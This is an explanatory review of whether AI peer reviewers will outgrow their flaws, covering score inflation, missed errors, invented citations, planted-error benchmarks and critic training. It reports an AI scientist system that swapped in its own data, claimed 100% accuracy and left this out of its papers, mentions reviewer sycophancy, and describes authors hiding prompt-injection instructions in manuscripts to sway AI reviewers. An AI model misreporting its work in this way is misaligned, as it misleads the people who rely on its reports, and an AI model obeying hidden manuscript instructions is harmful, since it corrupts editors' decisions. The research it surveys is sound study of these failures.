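# Whether AI reviewers of research papers will overcome their flaws as models improve

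## What AI reviewers do and which of their flaws are in dispute

Journals and scientific conferences use peer review to decide what to publish. An editor sends a submitted paper to a few researchers in the same field, who are usually unpaid and often anonymous. Each writes a referee report, which is a short assessment of the paper's strengths and weaknesses, sometimes with a score. An AI reviewer is a system built on one or more large language models (LLMs) that reads a research paper and produces such a report. AI reviewers have well-known faults, and researchers disagree about whether these faults will disappear as models improve.

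A referee has to find errors, judge how new and important the work is, and advise the editor on what to do with it. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which runs one of the largest conferences in the field, has reviewers score papers for significance and novelty, soundness, relevance and clarity. A referee can often test soundness with the paper alone, but novelty depends on everything already published, and significance depends partly on what other researchers will do with the result. Some editors also want the referee's own opinion, formed by firsthand experience, as Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026) write of their own policy at the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* (JCI) in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors*.

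### From one prompt to many steps

*Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that before about 2023, programs handled only parts of reviewing, such as predicting from a paper's features whether a conference would accept it. LLMs can read the whole manuscript, so the simplest AI reviewer is a single prompt containing the paper, some instructions, and a request for a report. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a test of this kind, in which models were given instructions taken directly from a conference's reviewer guidelines and returned scores from 1 to 5 on nine criteria.

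A slightly more elaborate method has the model fill in the review form one field at a time, using the earlier fields as context. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The resulting reviews looked thorough, with GPT-5's averaging 3,447 words, compared with 454 for the human reviews.

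Larger systems put a scaffold around the model, meaning a fixed program that decides which steps, tools and specialist prompts to run. In MARG, one of the systems that Wu and colleagues survey, a leader model assigns work to other models that specialise in the paper's experiments, clarity or impact. A separate group of models then goes over each comment and revises or deletes it. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues built a system for AAAI's 2026 conference (AAAI-26) that adds web search and a code interpreter to a similar sequence of steps (*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026). Other developers change the model itself. OpenReviewer, for instance, is a small Llama model further trained on 79,000 expert reviews.

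### Present use

Submissions have outgrown the supply of referees. AAAI-26 received more than 30,000, about twice as many as the year before, and Biswas and colleagues report that over 28,000 people served on the committee that handled them. Each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review got at least two human reviews and one AI review, which was labelled as AI-generated and gave no score. AAAI is continuing this pilot for its 2027 conference. Reviewers will see the AI review only after submitting their own, and humans will make every decision.

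In May 2026, Fichtl and colleagues collected the rules of 111 venues and found that 28 of 48 leading medical journals and 13 of 63 AI conferences prohibited reviewers from using AI. About half of the conferences allowed limited use, mostly for polishing language. Only two of the 111 venues, AAAI and the journal *IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging*, were running AI reviews themselves.

Several organisers are testing more limited forms of help. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, designed a trial for 2026 in which consenting reviewers are randomly assigned to work unaided, with an LLM, or with an LLM and structured guidance. NeurIPS also offers authors feedback from a Google system, and reviewers do not see the feedback. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, describes the same service at the International Conference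 on Machine Learning (ICML). In computational linguistics, ACL Rolling Review first invited reviewers to try a support tool called REVAS in March 2026, according to its *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026).

Publishers and review platforms took different approaches to AI in peer review in the autumn of 2026. In late October, Springer Nature and Google DeepMind announced that they were developing a peer review assistant (Times Higher Education, *Google DeepMind and Springer Nature to create AI peer review tool*, 2026). The same week, PREreview, a platform for open reviews, restated that it expects people to write all reviews (Sansing, *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews*, 2026). It had been receiving reviews that looked AI-written but didn't declare any AI use. In November, JCI kept its ban, which covers both editors and referees.

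Bans have had limited success. ICML 2026 placed reviewers under one of two policies, either a complete prohibition of LLMs or permission for limited assistance. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an anonymous survey of 1,486 people afterwards, in which 22.5% of those under the prohibition admitted using an LLM and 36.5% of those allowed some uses admitted going beyond them. The organisers had also hidden instructions in the papers to expose reviewers who pasted a paper into a chatbot, and they eventually rejected some 500 papers whose authors had broken the prohibition as reviewers, according to *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a researcher's sceptical blog post. The detection company Pangram classed 21% of 75,800 ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). This is one company's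 estimate with its own software, but it suggests that many of the AI reviews now reaching authors come from a referee with a chatbot, and probably from something closer to a single prompt than to the AAAI system.

### The flaws

The simplest complaint about AI reviewers is that they miss errors. Fichtl and colleagues split human reviews into separate concerns, had a model grade each one by seriousness, and checked which ones an AI report on the same paper also raised. GPT-5 raised 46% of the concerns graded essential. Concerns only roughly correspond to errors, since human referees can be wrong too. For a cleaner test, researchers insert a known mistake, called a planted error, into a real paper and check whether a reviewer finds it.

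A paper can contain errors even if each of its sentences is correct. One kind is a failure of research logic, the chain of support from a paper's method to its results, conclusions and claimed findings. Suppose a trial shows that a drug lowers cholesterol, and the authors conclude in the abstract that it prolongs life. The inference fails even if every number is right, so a reviewer who checks only the numbers will miss the error. Another kind is an omission, meaning information missing from the paper. If the authors dropped twelve patients from the analysis and never mentioned it, there may be no false sentence for a reviewer to catch.

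AI reviewers also invent citations, or cite a real paper for something it does not contain. An author may read in a review that somebody did the same work in 2019, then fail to find the cited article. Researchers complain that the references in AI-written reviews are often wrong or non-existent, according to TecnoAndroid's *Peer review e intelligenza artificiale*, an Italian news report.

Then there are the scores. On 50 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, human reviewers gave a mean of 4.3, GPT-5 gave 6.8, and two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3, both gave 7.9. The inflation matters less than it seems in GPT-5's case, because its scores at least tended to rise and fall with the human ones (a correlation of 0.62), and an editor could mark them all down. The scores from Llama and Qwen showed no significant relation to the human scores, so no such correction would rescue them. Verma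 found similar generosity in OpenAI's models. Of 137 papers from a 2017 conference that accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and o3-mini accepted nearly all, while o3 and GPT-5 accepted about two-thirds. (The comparison with the conference's own rate is fair only if the 137 papers were a representative sample of what it received.)

AI reviewers have a different kind of weakness in judging novelty. A model without access to an earlier paper may praise a new one that repeats it, and a model with access may still fail to identify which differences matter. James Zou, a Stanford computer scientist who has run large trials of AI help for reviewers, said in March 2026 in Stanford HAI's *AI’s Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* that AI is strong at finding checkable inconsistencies but weak at judging novelty and significance. He added that its subjective assessments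 can border on sycophancy.

AI reviews may also resemble one another. TecnoAndroid reports that two Italian researchers, Giovanni Tripepi and Maria Fusaro, sent a paper to an international journal and got back two identical reviews. Tripepi concluded that both referees had used the same AI. Editors ask for more than one review to get independent opinions, and the second review here did not add one.

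Finally, authors can game an AI reviewer. The crudest way is to include instructions for the model to write a favourable report, hidden from human readers of the manuscript. The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) reports that some researchers have been caught trying this. AAAI now lists such prompt injection as a punishable ethics violation, along with plagiarism.

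### Counting hits and false alarms

Two numbers do most of the work in measuring how well a reviewer finds errors. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of known errors that the reviewer reports. The false-positive rate is the share of the reviewer's reported problems that judges find not to be real. Take a paper with ten planted errors, and a reviewer that reports twelve problems. Six match planted errors, two are genuine faults that nobody planted, and four are mistaken. The detection rate is 6/10, or 60%; the false-positive rate is 4/12, or 33%. (Statisticians would call the latter a false discovery rate, because the denominator is the reviewer's own list.)

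Neither the detection rate nor the false-positive rate means much alone. If the same reviewer lists forty problems, it might catch nine of the ten planted errors but also make 25 baseless complaints, raising its detection rate to 90% and its false-positive rate to 62.5%. The number of concerns affects real comparisons in a similar way. In the tests by Fichtl and colleagues, GPT-5's reports contained a median of 36 concerns, against 11 in a human report. On the ICLR papers, GPT-5's reports covered 52% of the concerns the human reviewers had raised between them, while a single human reviewer covered 27% of those the others had raised. Once the researchers allowed for the number of concerns, GPT-5 did about as well as the humans.

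When several reviewers read the same paper, the useful measure is pooled detection, the share of errors that at least one of them finds. Two reviewers who each find six of a paper's ten errors may together find all ten, or only six if they both find the same ones.

### Three remedies and three questions

One proposed remedy is to wait for stronger frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models available at a given date. This relies on the scaling argument, the claim that reviewing flaws will shrink as general model capability grows, without special remedies. A second remedy is grounding, which bases a reviewer's statements on evidence it has retrieved, such as the text of a cited paper, instead of on the model's memory. A third is agentic tooling, which lets the model work in several steps and use tools such as search, code execution and computer algebra. In practice grounding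 and tooling overlap, since a reviewer usually needs a search tool to retrieve its evidence.

Arguments about whether AI reviewers will improve often run together three questions:

1. Does the flaw shrink when a stronger model replaces a weaker one and nothing else changes?
2. Does it shrink only when the model also gets added tools?
3. Would it remain with both the stronger model and the tools?

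The effect of a better model and the effect of the scaffold around it call for different evidence. Verma gave six models the same instructions, so that test bears on the model alone, and the lower acceptance rates of o3 and GPT-5 give the scaling argument modest support. Biswas and colleagues tested the scaffold and its tools by comparing their AAAI system with a plain LLM-written review, which leaves open whether a later model would still need them. Fichtl and colleagues sensibly switched web search off so that the models could not look up the original reviews, but their low coverage figures therefore cannot show what a reviewer with search would have missed.

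Whether a flaw would remain with both is the hardest of these questions to settle, because every observed failure involves particular models with particular tools. Believers in the scaling argument can reply that the next model will do better, and GPT-5 has already had successors. A case that a flaw will persist therefore needs either evidence that it has remained over several generations of models while other flaws diminished, or a reason in principle why better models couldn't overcome it. The undisclosed exclusion of patients may be an example of the second, since even a more intelligent model couldn't detect the exclusion if there were no trace of it in the paper or in any source the system can reach.

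"Overcome" could mean that AI reviewers stop making an error, or only that they make it no more often than human reviewers, who also miss plenty. King and Worthington (2026) apply the second standard in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, arguing that AI reviews are already better than those of well-paid experts. Even if they are right, an AI review could be better than a human one and still contain an invented citation. How much that matters depends on how the review is used. A conference that adds an AI report to two human ones can tolerate a flaw that its referees will notice, but a journal that no longer routinely used human referees could not count on anyone noticing it. King and Worthington consider this a realistic option for some journals, according to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*. Meeting either standard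 would presumably not satisfy JCI's editors, who want the opinion of a person who has worked in the field.

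## The case that the flaws are temporary

People who think AI reviewers are outgrowing their flaws usually mean particular flaws. Bryan Wilder means those that concern soundness in *What's next for machine learning peer review?* As an area chair at NeurIPS, he uses referees' reports to decide which papers to recommend, and he finds most of the reports unhelpful. He had earlier written about the dangers of LLM reviewing, but he now believes that LLMs judge soundness better than the average conference review does, because they catch more errors in proofs and code and are less likely to misunderstand the paper. He concedes that beating the current system is "a pretty low bar". If a research community clearly wrote down its standards for sound methods, he would expect current frontier models to apply them much better than the average reviewer. He gives no measurements, and says that nobody should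 decide the matter on impressions alone.

The founders of the Alignment journal, a forthcoming journal for research on making AI systems act as people intend, have had to decide how much reviewing software to build. They apply the scaling argument to this decision and are wary of building much, because custom programs wrapped around a model can be "quickly made obsolete by improved models". They are also unsure whether commercial reviewing services such as Refine and Reviewer3 offer enough beyond a good prompt to a frontier model.

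Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, is more hopeful about Refine. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through general models and two commercial tools, including Refine. In June 2026 Refine found 57 of the errors, and GPT-5.5, the best general model, found 71. Litvak still thinks Refine would probably overtake the general models if its makers had better tests and used more computing power on its weak areas. He too expects improvement, but expects some of it to come from the scaffold.

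A different diagnosis comes from Wei, Holt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper calling for AI assistance throughout conference reviewing. They had an LLM predict the ratings that reviewers first gave to ICLR 2025 papers. Working from the paper and two worked examples, it missed by 2.3 points on average. They deny that this reveals "a fundamental limitation of LLMs" and blame the public data, which rarely record why a reviewer changed a score or how an area chair weighed conflicting reports. Better models alone would not supply those records. (They also allow that reviewing may be too subjective for any prediction to be very accurate.)

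Explicit forecasts are more guarded. Asked about the division of labour between scientists and AI, Zou told Stanford HAI that humans must make the final editorial decisions, and said of the future only that "Perhaps as AI improves, this might evolve". Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, reports that researchers expect AI to keep supporting them but not fully replace them. Inside Higher Ed also reported King and Worthington's claim that AI reviews are already better than the best human ones, but that claim is about the present. The general argument draws on what these people say but goes further than any of them, since none predicts that every flaw will disappear.

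### The argument in steps

The argument has three premises:

1. Most flaws of AI reviewers are cases of weak general reasoning, limited context or missing information. (A model's context is the amount of text it can take in at once.)
2. Models are improving fast in all three respects.
3. Gains in these general abilities carry over to reviewing.

It follows that AI reviewers will lose most of their flaws as models improve. This conclusion does not follow without the third premise, which is easy to leave out because it sounds like common sense.

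Premise 1 fits many of the familiar faults. A reviewer that overlooks a wrong sign in a derivation has reasoned badly. If it misses that the abstract contradicts a table twenty pages later, it may have lost track of a long document. If it praises a method as new when somebody published it in 2019, it lacks a fact. But the premise covers missing facts only if a better system could find them somewhere, so it does not cover the undisclosed removal of patients from a trial.

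It also requires that the flaw come from a lack of ability, and inflated scores may not. A model could be able to identify a mediocre paper and still score it too high because it tends to please its user. A more intelligent model with the same tendency would be just as generous. Wilder makes a similar exception for taste. He fears that researchers will end up writing for the preferences of a few LLMs, a danger he says "is not solved by increases in capabilities". Two very able reviewers can still like the same kind of paper. How much these exceptions matter depends on how one counts flaws, which the word "most" in premise 1 leaves open.

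### The capability record

The most striking evidence for premise 2 comes from mathematics. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult problems maintained by the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch published a corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems in June 2026, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections may have contributed to the rise, since a model gets no credit for a right answer when the answer key is wrong, but they could hardly explain most of a gain of over 90 points in 14 months.

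Models can also work through longer tasks without going wrong. The research organisation METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. By May 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. The exact pace is uncertain because METR corrected its method between the two estimates, lowering recent figures by up to a fifth, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

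The record is harder to interpret for flaws caused by missing information. A new model knows more than its predecessor, but its knowledge still stops at a cut-off date, and a referee judging novelty most needs papers from the last few months. A search tool can supply them, but then the improvement comes partly from the tool and not only from scaling.

Premise 3 is the weakest of the three. A FrontierMath problem is a question with a definite answer, but a referee has to work out what to question in a manuscript that is probably mostly right, and any fault may be in a sentence that nobody would think to check. The referee also has to follow the author's method and decide whether it is good enough for the claim, whereas a solver can choose any method that works. Wrong attempts also do more harm in refereeing. Someone who solves a problem on the tenth try has still solved it, but a referee who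 raises ten objections and is right about one has wasted the author's time with the other nine.

Litvak's results weakly suggest that refereeing and hard mathematics depend on different abilities. He ran two of OpenAI's models both with high reasoning effort and with none. The extra reasoning took GPT-5.5 from 66 errors to 71 but took GPT-5.4 from 60 to 56, and Litvak warns against reading anything into gaps of a few errors. If refereeing depended mainly on the long chains of reasoning that hard mathematics demands, the extra reasoning would probably have brought a clearer benefit.

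A defender of premise 3 can reply that reviewing ought to be easier than research. In a 2025 proposal summarised by the Alignment journal's founders, Allen-Zhu and Xu rank four tasks from easiest to hardest: settling a dispute in which author and reviewer both present their arguments, checking a review for mistakes, writing a review, and writing the paper. They judged frontier models at the time reliable at the first task and close to managing the second. If this ranking is right, a model that can do good research will also be able to review it, so progress in research should bring progress in reviewing.

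The ranking is plausible for people, since scientists generally learn to criticise papers before they write good ones. It is less obvious for models, which may acquire abilities in a different order. A model can produce a correct result with a familiar method and still miss the flaw in an unfamiliar experimental design. Allen-Zhu and Xu's supporting experiments concerned a single paper that ICLR had rejected, so they are weak evidence that the ranking holds in general.

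### Flaws that have already shrunk

Defenders can also point to limitations that once looked basic but have receded. Short context is the best example. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the standard version accepted about 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while a research paper often runs to tens of thousands. Reviewing systems had to truncate the paper or feed it to the model in pieces. DeepSeek's 2026 report on its V4 models describes a context of a million tokens, more than enough for the text of an ordinary paper.

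A model may not make good use of a paper even when the whole text fits in its context. *PaperAudit-Bench* (Tu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find errors planted in NeurIPS papers. GPT-5 found 51% of them when it read the whole paper in one pass, and 62% when a scaffold had it read section by section with a summary of the whole paper. Some of that gain may come from the extra passes. But detection was worse without the summary, especially for contradictions between distant sections, which suggests that models of that generation still had difficulty keeping track of a whole paper. The Alignment journal's founders also consider LLMs limited on questions that require an integrated understanding of a long document. Length itself is largely no longer a limit, and models have become better at using long texts, but nobody has measured that improvement well.

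The failure to read figures is a weaker example of a temporary flaw. Early AI reviewers often received only the text extracted from a paper, so they could not see its plots. Frontier models now accept images, and Tu and colleagues gave the figures to the models that could take them. But it is unclear whether the models read figures well enough to referee them. Litvak introduced his errors by deleting and altering text, so his test gives little evidence of whether a model would notice that a curve contradicts its caption. In King and Worthington's comparison, the AI reviews got higher ratings than the human ones for their comments on figures and tables, according to Inside Higher Ed, but a good rating does not establish that the model read the plot correctly.

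Simple planted errors may be another case. Litvak had to discard his first set as "too basic" because the general models found the errors as soon as he ran them. He made the later ones harder, often by deleting a sentence that a careful reader would need. Models in early 2026 could therefore find the simplest mistakes, but we can't tell how recent that ability is without running older models on the same set.

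Rising agreement between AI and human reviewers is more doubtful evidence of progress. Wei and colleagues found that an LLM reproduced 39% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had named in ICLR 2024 papers and 63% for ICLR 2025, but the two figures cover different papers and different human reviews. Wei and colleagues mention better models as a possible cause of the increase, but also the growing amount of AI-assisted writing in the human reviews, which may be easier for an LLM to match.

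### Planted errors as training data

Developers can train a model specifically to find faults, without waiting for general progress, if they have enough examples with reliable answers. Human referee reports are an imperfect source because referees overlook things and contradict one another. Developers can instead plant errors in papers. Because they know what each error is and where it is, a program can mark the model's attempts without consulting an expert each time, and the supply of examples has no obvious limit. Litvak published his whole benchmark, even though publication spoils it as a test, because he reasoned that planting errors in ten new papers should be straightforward.

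Tu and colleagues tried this kind of training. They started with 220 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had selected for oral presentation in 2025, because such papers should contain few obvious errors. They had LLMs insert 10 to 20 errors into each, then removed failed or implausible edits, which left a little over ten errors per altered paper.

They trained three small open models on 5,161 examples from the ICLR and NeurIPS papers. In the first stage, the models learned from sections with planted errors, paired with descriptions of those errors. In the second, the models tried to find the errors themselves and were rewarded for precision (the share of reported errors that matched planted ones) and conciseness, weighted 0.6 and 0.4, with penalties for empty or badly formatted answers.

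The test used 1,209 altered sections of ICML papers, with an average of 1.11 errors per section. Tu and colleagues scored the models by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, which is high only when both are. They first limited each model to one guess per section, then removed the limit.

| Model | F1, one guess (%) | Detection rate, unlimited guesses (%) | Precision, unlimited guesses (%) |
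|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 16.6 | 40.5 | 38.5 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 55.1 | 56.6 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 55.8 | 57.1 | 63.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.6 | 75.4 | 27.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.3 | 82.0 | 20.5 |

With one guess, the trained 8-billion-parameter model did slightly better than two of the leading models of 2025. With unlimited guesses, the large models found far more of the planted errors, but they also made many guesses that matched none of them. The comparison is a little unfair to the large models, because real flaws that nobody had planted counted as wrong guesses.

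These gains did not appear in an independent test. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) ran the 14-billion-parameter detector on whole papers, and it caught 2.3% of planted errors in astrophysics and 2.8% in machine learning, the field it was built for.

Several differences between the tests could explain the collapse. Tu and colleagues gave the detector short sections that nearly always contained an error, while most passages of a whole paper contain none. Their reward included no separate credit for finding every error, which matters little when there is only one. The detector may also have learned to recognise the style of the inserted errors. Its training errors came from eight LLMs, including GPT-5, and its test errors came mainly from GPT-5 and o4-mini. Tu and colleagues observed that models were often more precise on errors they had written themselves,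 so LLM-made errors probably carry traces of their source. No experiment has yet distinguished between these explanations.

The training-data argument still holds after this result, but "unlimited" now looks like an overstatement. Errors are easy to plant but much harder to make resemble researchers' own mistakes. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that their planted errors cannot fully represent natural ones. Litvak needed several rounds to produce a usable set, did not check all 100 errors by hand, and calls verification the bottleneck.

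*PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) used 23,215 criticisms of ICLR submissions rather than planted errors. The criticisms covered 989 submissions from 2020 to 2023, and human reviewers had written 62% of them and an LLM the rest. Ryu and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each criticism rested on correct premises and whether it threatened a main claim of the paper. Only 27% met both conditions. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write criticisms that met both, using F1 as the reward because it measures thoroughness as well as accuracy.

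On 100 submissions kept out of training, the small model's F1 rose from 11.2% to 45.1%, compared with 39.1% for Claude Opus 5, a frontier model of July 2026. Opus 5 recovered more of the reference criticisms (74% to the small model's 51%) but made many more that the grader rejected. The training also carried over to papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, where the small model's F1 rose from 22.7% to 58.7%.

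GPT-5.4 both labelled the criticisms and graded the test, so the trained model may have learned to produce criticisms that GPT-5.4 approves more than to find real faults. Two checks reduce this worry but don't remove it. The trained model kept its lead when Gemini 3.8 Flash did the grading, although GPT-5.4 had still approved the reference criticisms. And on 226 criticisms of seven papers, GPT-5.4 agreed with three human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. Ryu and colleagues left out criticisms that cite other work, so their results don't apply to judgements of novelty.

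Their experiment also gives a rough idea of how much general capability helps by itself. Among Qwen3 models without the special training, larger ones did better, which fits the scaling argument. But even in its reasoning mode, the largest reached an F1 of only 19.2%, with nearly sixty times as many parameters as the 4-billion-parameter model. The small model scored more than twice that after training. If that pattern holds for other models, developers may be able to train away many of the flaws well before general progress would remove them.

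## The case that some flaws will persist

A flaw can persist as models improve only if it has a cause other than a lack of ability. Critics of the scaling argument point to the human reviews that models learn from, the information that authors withhold, the difference between noticing a problem in a paper and reporting it, the growing use of AI to write papers, and the referee's role in choosing what science should value. Some of these arguments are much stronger than others.

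### Learning from human referees

Developers who train AI reviewers have mostly relied on human referee reports, and the evidence on referees in *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, by Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues, is discouraging. In a 1998 experiment, Godlee and colleagues planted eight weaknesses of design or analysis in a manuscript. Referees found two on average, and 16% of them found none. Later experiments gave similar results, and training the referees brought a small improvement that did not last beyond six months. Referees of the same manuscript also agree little, with an average kappa of about 0.17. (Kappa is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 when they always agree.)

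A model that learns to reproduce such reports will pass over the same things referees do, and a more capable model may just reproduce the reports more faithfully. Wei and colleagues similarly warn that public review data push models towards imitating outcomes. In their ICLR 2025 test, the LLM reproduced 93% of the strengths that human reviewers had named and 63% of the weaknesses. Strengths are presumably easier to guess because authors state them in the abstract, whereas reviewers usually have to work out the weaknesses themselves.

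Noise alone does not limit how good a model trained on referee reports can become, though. Suppose each referee independently finds a quarter of a paper's errors. Three referees would together find 58% (1 − 0.75³), and twenty would find over 99%. A model trained on thousands of reports could therefore learn to look for more kinds of error than any one referee does, so long as referees miss different things. But it could not learn from those reports to look for an error that the whole field overlooks.

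Developers also have other sources of feedback. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes critics of computer code that were trained on the results of running the programs, without any human-written critiques. For research papers, the nearest equivalent is a planted error. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) object to judging AI reviewers mainly by their resemblance to human ones, and test them on 1,164 contradictions planted in 257 conference papers. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to map each paper's claims, evidence and methods as a network, and graded contradictions by their distance from a main claim. The reviewers found fewer of the distant contradictions, perhaps because papers repeat their main claims, which gives a reader more chances to notice a clash.

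The imitation argument therefore holds only where human opinion is the sole standard for a correct answer, as when a referee judges whether a study's question was worth asking.

### What the manuscript leaves out

Better reasoning will not let an AI reviewer discover a fact that the authors withheld from the paper and that left no trace elsewhere. They may have run twelve analyses and reported only the one that worked, invented the data, or never carried out the experiment. The resulting paper could be word for word the same as an honest one.

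Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied this problem in AI scientist systems, which design experiments, run them and write the paper. They gave one system, The AI Scientist v2, a classification task and in several runs deliberately corrupted 20% of the test labels, so the expected accuracy of a sound method was at most 80%. In two of those runs, the system reported 100%. It had used only part of the researchers' data or replaced it with its own, and it sometimes left this out of its papers.

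Luo and colleagues then had a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash audit such projects for four faults, including leakage of test data into training and selective reporting of good results. Half the projects in each test had the fault. From the paper alone, the model was right 51% of the time, about the same as chance. When it also had the code and a log of every step, it was right 74% of the time, and its accuracy on data leakage rose from 45.5% to 80%.

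They conclude that journals should require logs and code for AI-generated research. This is the best answer to the argument, since it means that submission rules cause part of the limit. An AI reviewer can also read thousands of lines of logs that a volunteer would skip.

Preregistration, in which researchers deposit a dated plan of their analysis before collecting data, offers a similar check on human research, but referees seldom use it. *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (Hullman, 2026) cites an analysis of 201 articles in PLOS journals, and only 14% of them had a review that mentioned looking at the plan. An AI reviewer could compare every preregistered paper with its plan.

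Invented data can also leave traces. If 25 people answer on a whole-number scale, their mean answer must be a multiple of 0.04, so a reported mean of 3.47 is impossible. Brown and Heathers devised this check, called the GRIM test, and found inconsistent means in about half of the psychology articles they tested, according to Porsdam Mann and colleagues. Many of these inconsistencies are probably mistakes rather than fraud.

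All these remedies need honest records. When Luo and colleagues planted data leakage in a project, they altered its logs to match, but someone trying to deceive a reviewer would make the logs look clean. Much laboratory work leaves no automatic log. Even with the full records, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. A careful fabricator will probably fool AI reviewers for as long as they judge only documents. Such a person also fools human referees, so AI reviewers will still fall short if they have to be free of error, but this flaw may not make them worse than people.

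### Noticing a flaw and naming it

A reviewer can sense that a paper is weak without being able to say why. Or a reviewer may agree that the control group is inadequate when an editor asks, but not raise the problem unprompted. If models behave this way, judging them by their answers to direct questions will overestimate how many flaws they would raise in a report.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI measured a gap of the first kind, using models that predate ChatGPT. They distinguished generation (producing an answer), discrimination (telling whether an answer has flaws) and critique (pointing out a flaw in words). The main task was to summarise one aspect of a short text. They trained each model on all three abilities together, so that a failure to name a flaw would not come from the critic being a weaker model than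 the discriminator.

To put the abilities on one scale, they measured the quality of the answers that each one yields:

- For generation, they took the average quality of a single answer.
- For discrimination, the model wrote two answers and they kept the one it judged less likely to be flawed.
- For critique, the model wrote two answers and criticised both, and they kept the one in which, according to human judges, it had exposed the less serious flaw.

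A perfect selector would score 75% when its choice is compared with a random member of the same pair. Half the time the two are the same answer, which counts as half a win, and half the time the random answer is the worse one, so the selector wins. Choosing at random would score 50%.

When judging summaries, the models were better at telling that one was poor (discrimination) than at saying what was wrong with it (critique), and the gap stayed about the same from the weakest model to the strongest. Among the artificial tasks, the models also did better at discrimination on a logic puzzle, but they did better at critique on addition and a reading-comprehension test.

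A gap that does not shrink with scale would support the case that some flaws will persist. But Saunders and colleagues trained their models only on human demonstrations, and they acknowledge that reinforcement learning had significantly improved similar models. They also suggest that part of such a gap may not reflect flaws that the model noticed but did not mention. A model might predict a flaw without having found one, because it recognises the writing style of a person whose summaries tend to be poor.

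Later researchers trained critics more directly. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes CriticGPT, a relative of GPT-4 that learned from human comparisons of critiques. Its developers also generated many candidate critiques of each answer and scored them by this rule:

score = estimated quality + (bonus × number of passages highlighted as problems)

The bonus favours critiques that raise more problems, while the quality estimate penalises invented or trivial ones. The method produced longer, more complete critiques with fewer invented problems. How readily a model reports problems therefore depends partly on a setting that developers can adjust.

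AI reviewers' failure to notice missing information may be harder to fix. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested five kinds of remedy for this failure in models that check AI-written clinical notes, including taking several votes on each note and letting an optimiser rewrite the prompt. None made detection good enough to use. People may not share this weakness. In an earlier study, physicians who checked AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each, though the task and the texts were different. The five remedies changed the instructions or the procedure without retraining the model, so the result does not rule out the sort of training that helped with code. The successes with code also do not show that the gap has closed for research papers, where Wei and colleagues still report trouble with faulty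 reasoning.

### Stronger authors and more submissions

Researchers increasingly write papers using the same models that might review them. Suppose an author has a frontier model check a manuscript, then corrects every error it finds. The remaining errors are those the model missed, so a reviewer built on the same model will probably miss most of them too, however capable it is. If manuscripts improve along with reviewers, reviewers may not catch a larger share of the errors in new submissions.

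This would be an odd failure, since the published papers would contain fewer errors. There is also some evidence that critics can keep pace with authors. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but were still better at criticising their own summaries than smaller models were at criticising theirs, though they had no strong reason to think this trend was fundamental. Even a much weaker critic can help. In *Critique-RL* (2025), a critic with 7 billion parameters improved the answers of a model with 72 billion, although less capable models gained more.

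The number of papers is a more serious problem than their polish. In a blog post, *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, Hullman cites reports that ACL, a computational linguistics conference, received over 17,000 submissions in its latest cycle, up from about 10,000. The machine-learning journal TMLR used to receive 500 submissions roughly every 60 days and now receives that many every 19.

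Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, use a mathematical model to explain how a rise in submissions can feed on itself. An elite journal has room for a fixed share of a field's papers, and each author has a rough idea of how good their own paper is. Submitting has a cost *c*, which includes the delay if the journal says no, and acceptance brings a reward *v*. An author therefore submits when

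(probability of acceptance) × *v* > *c*.

The referee's score is the paper's true quality plus random noise, and the journal accepts the papers with the highest scores. If the reward for acceptance is five times the cost of submitting, anyone with more than a 20% chance of acceptance will submit.

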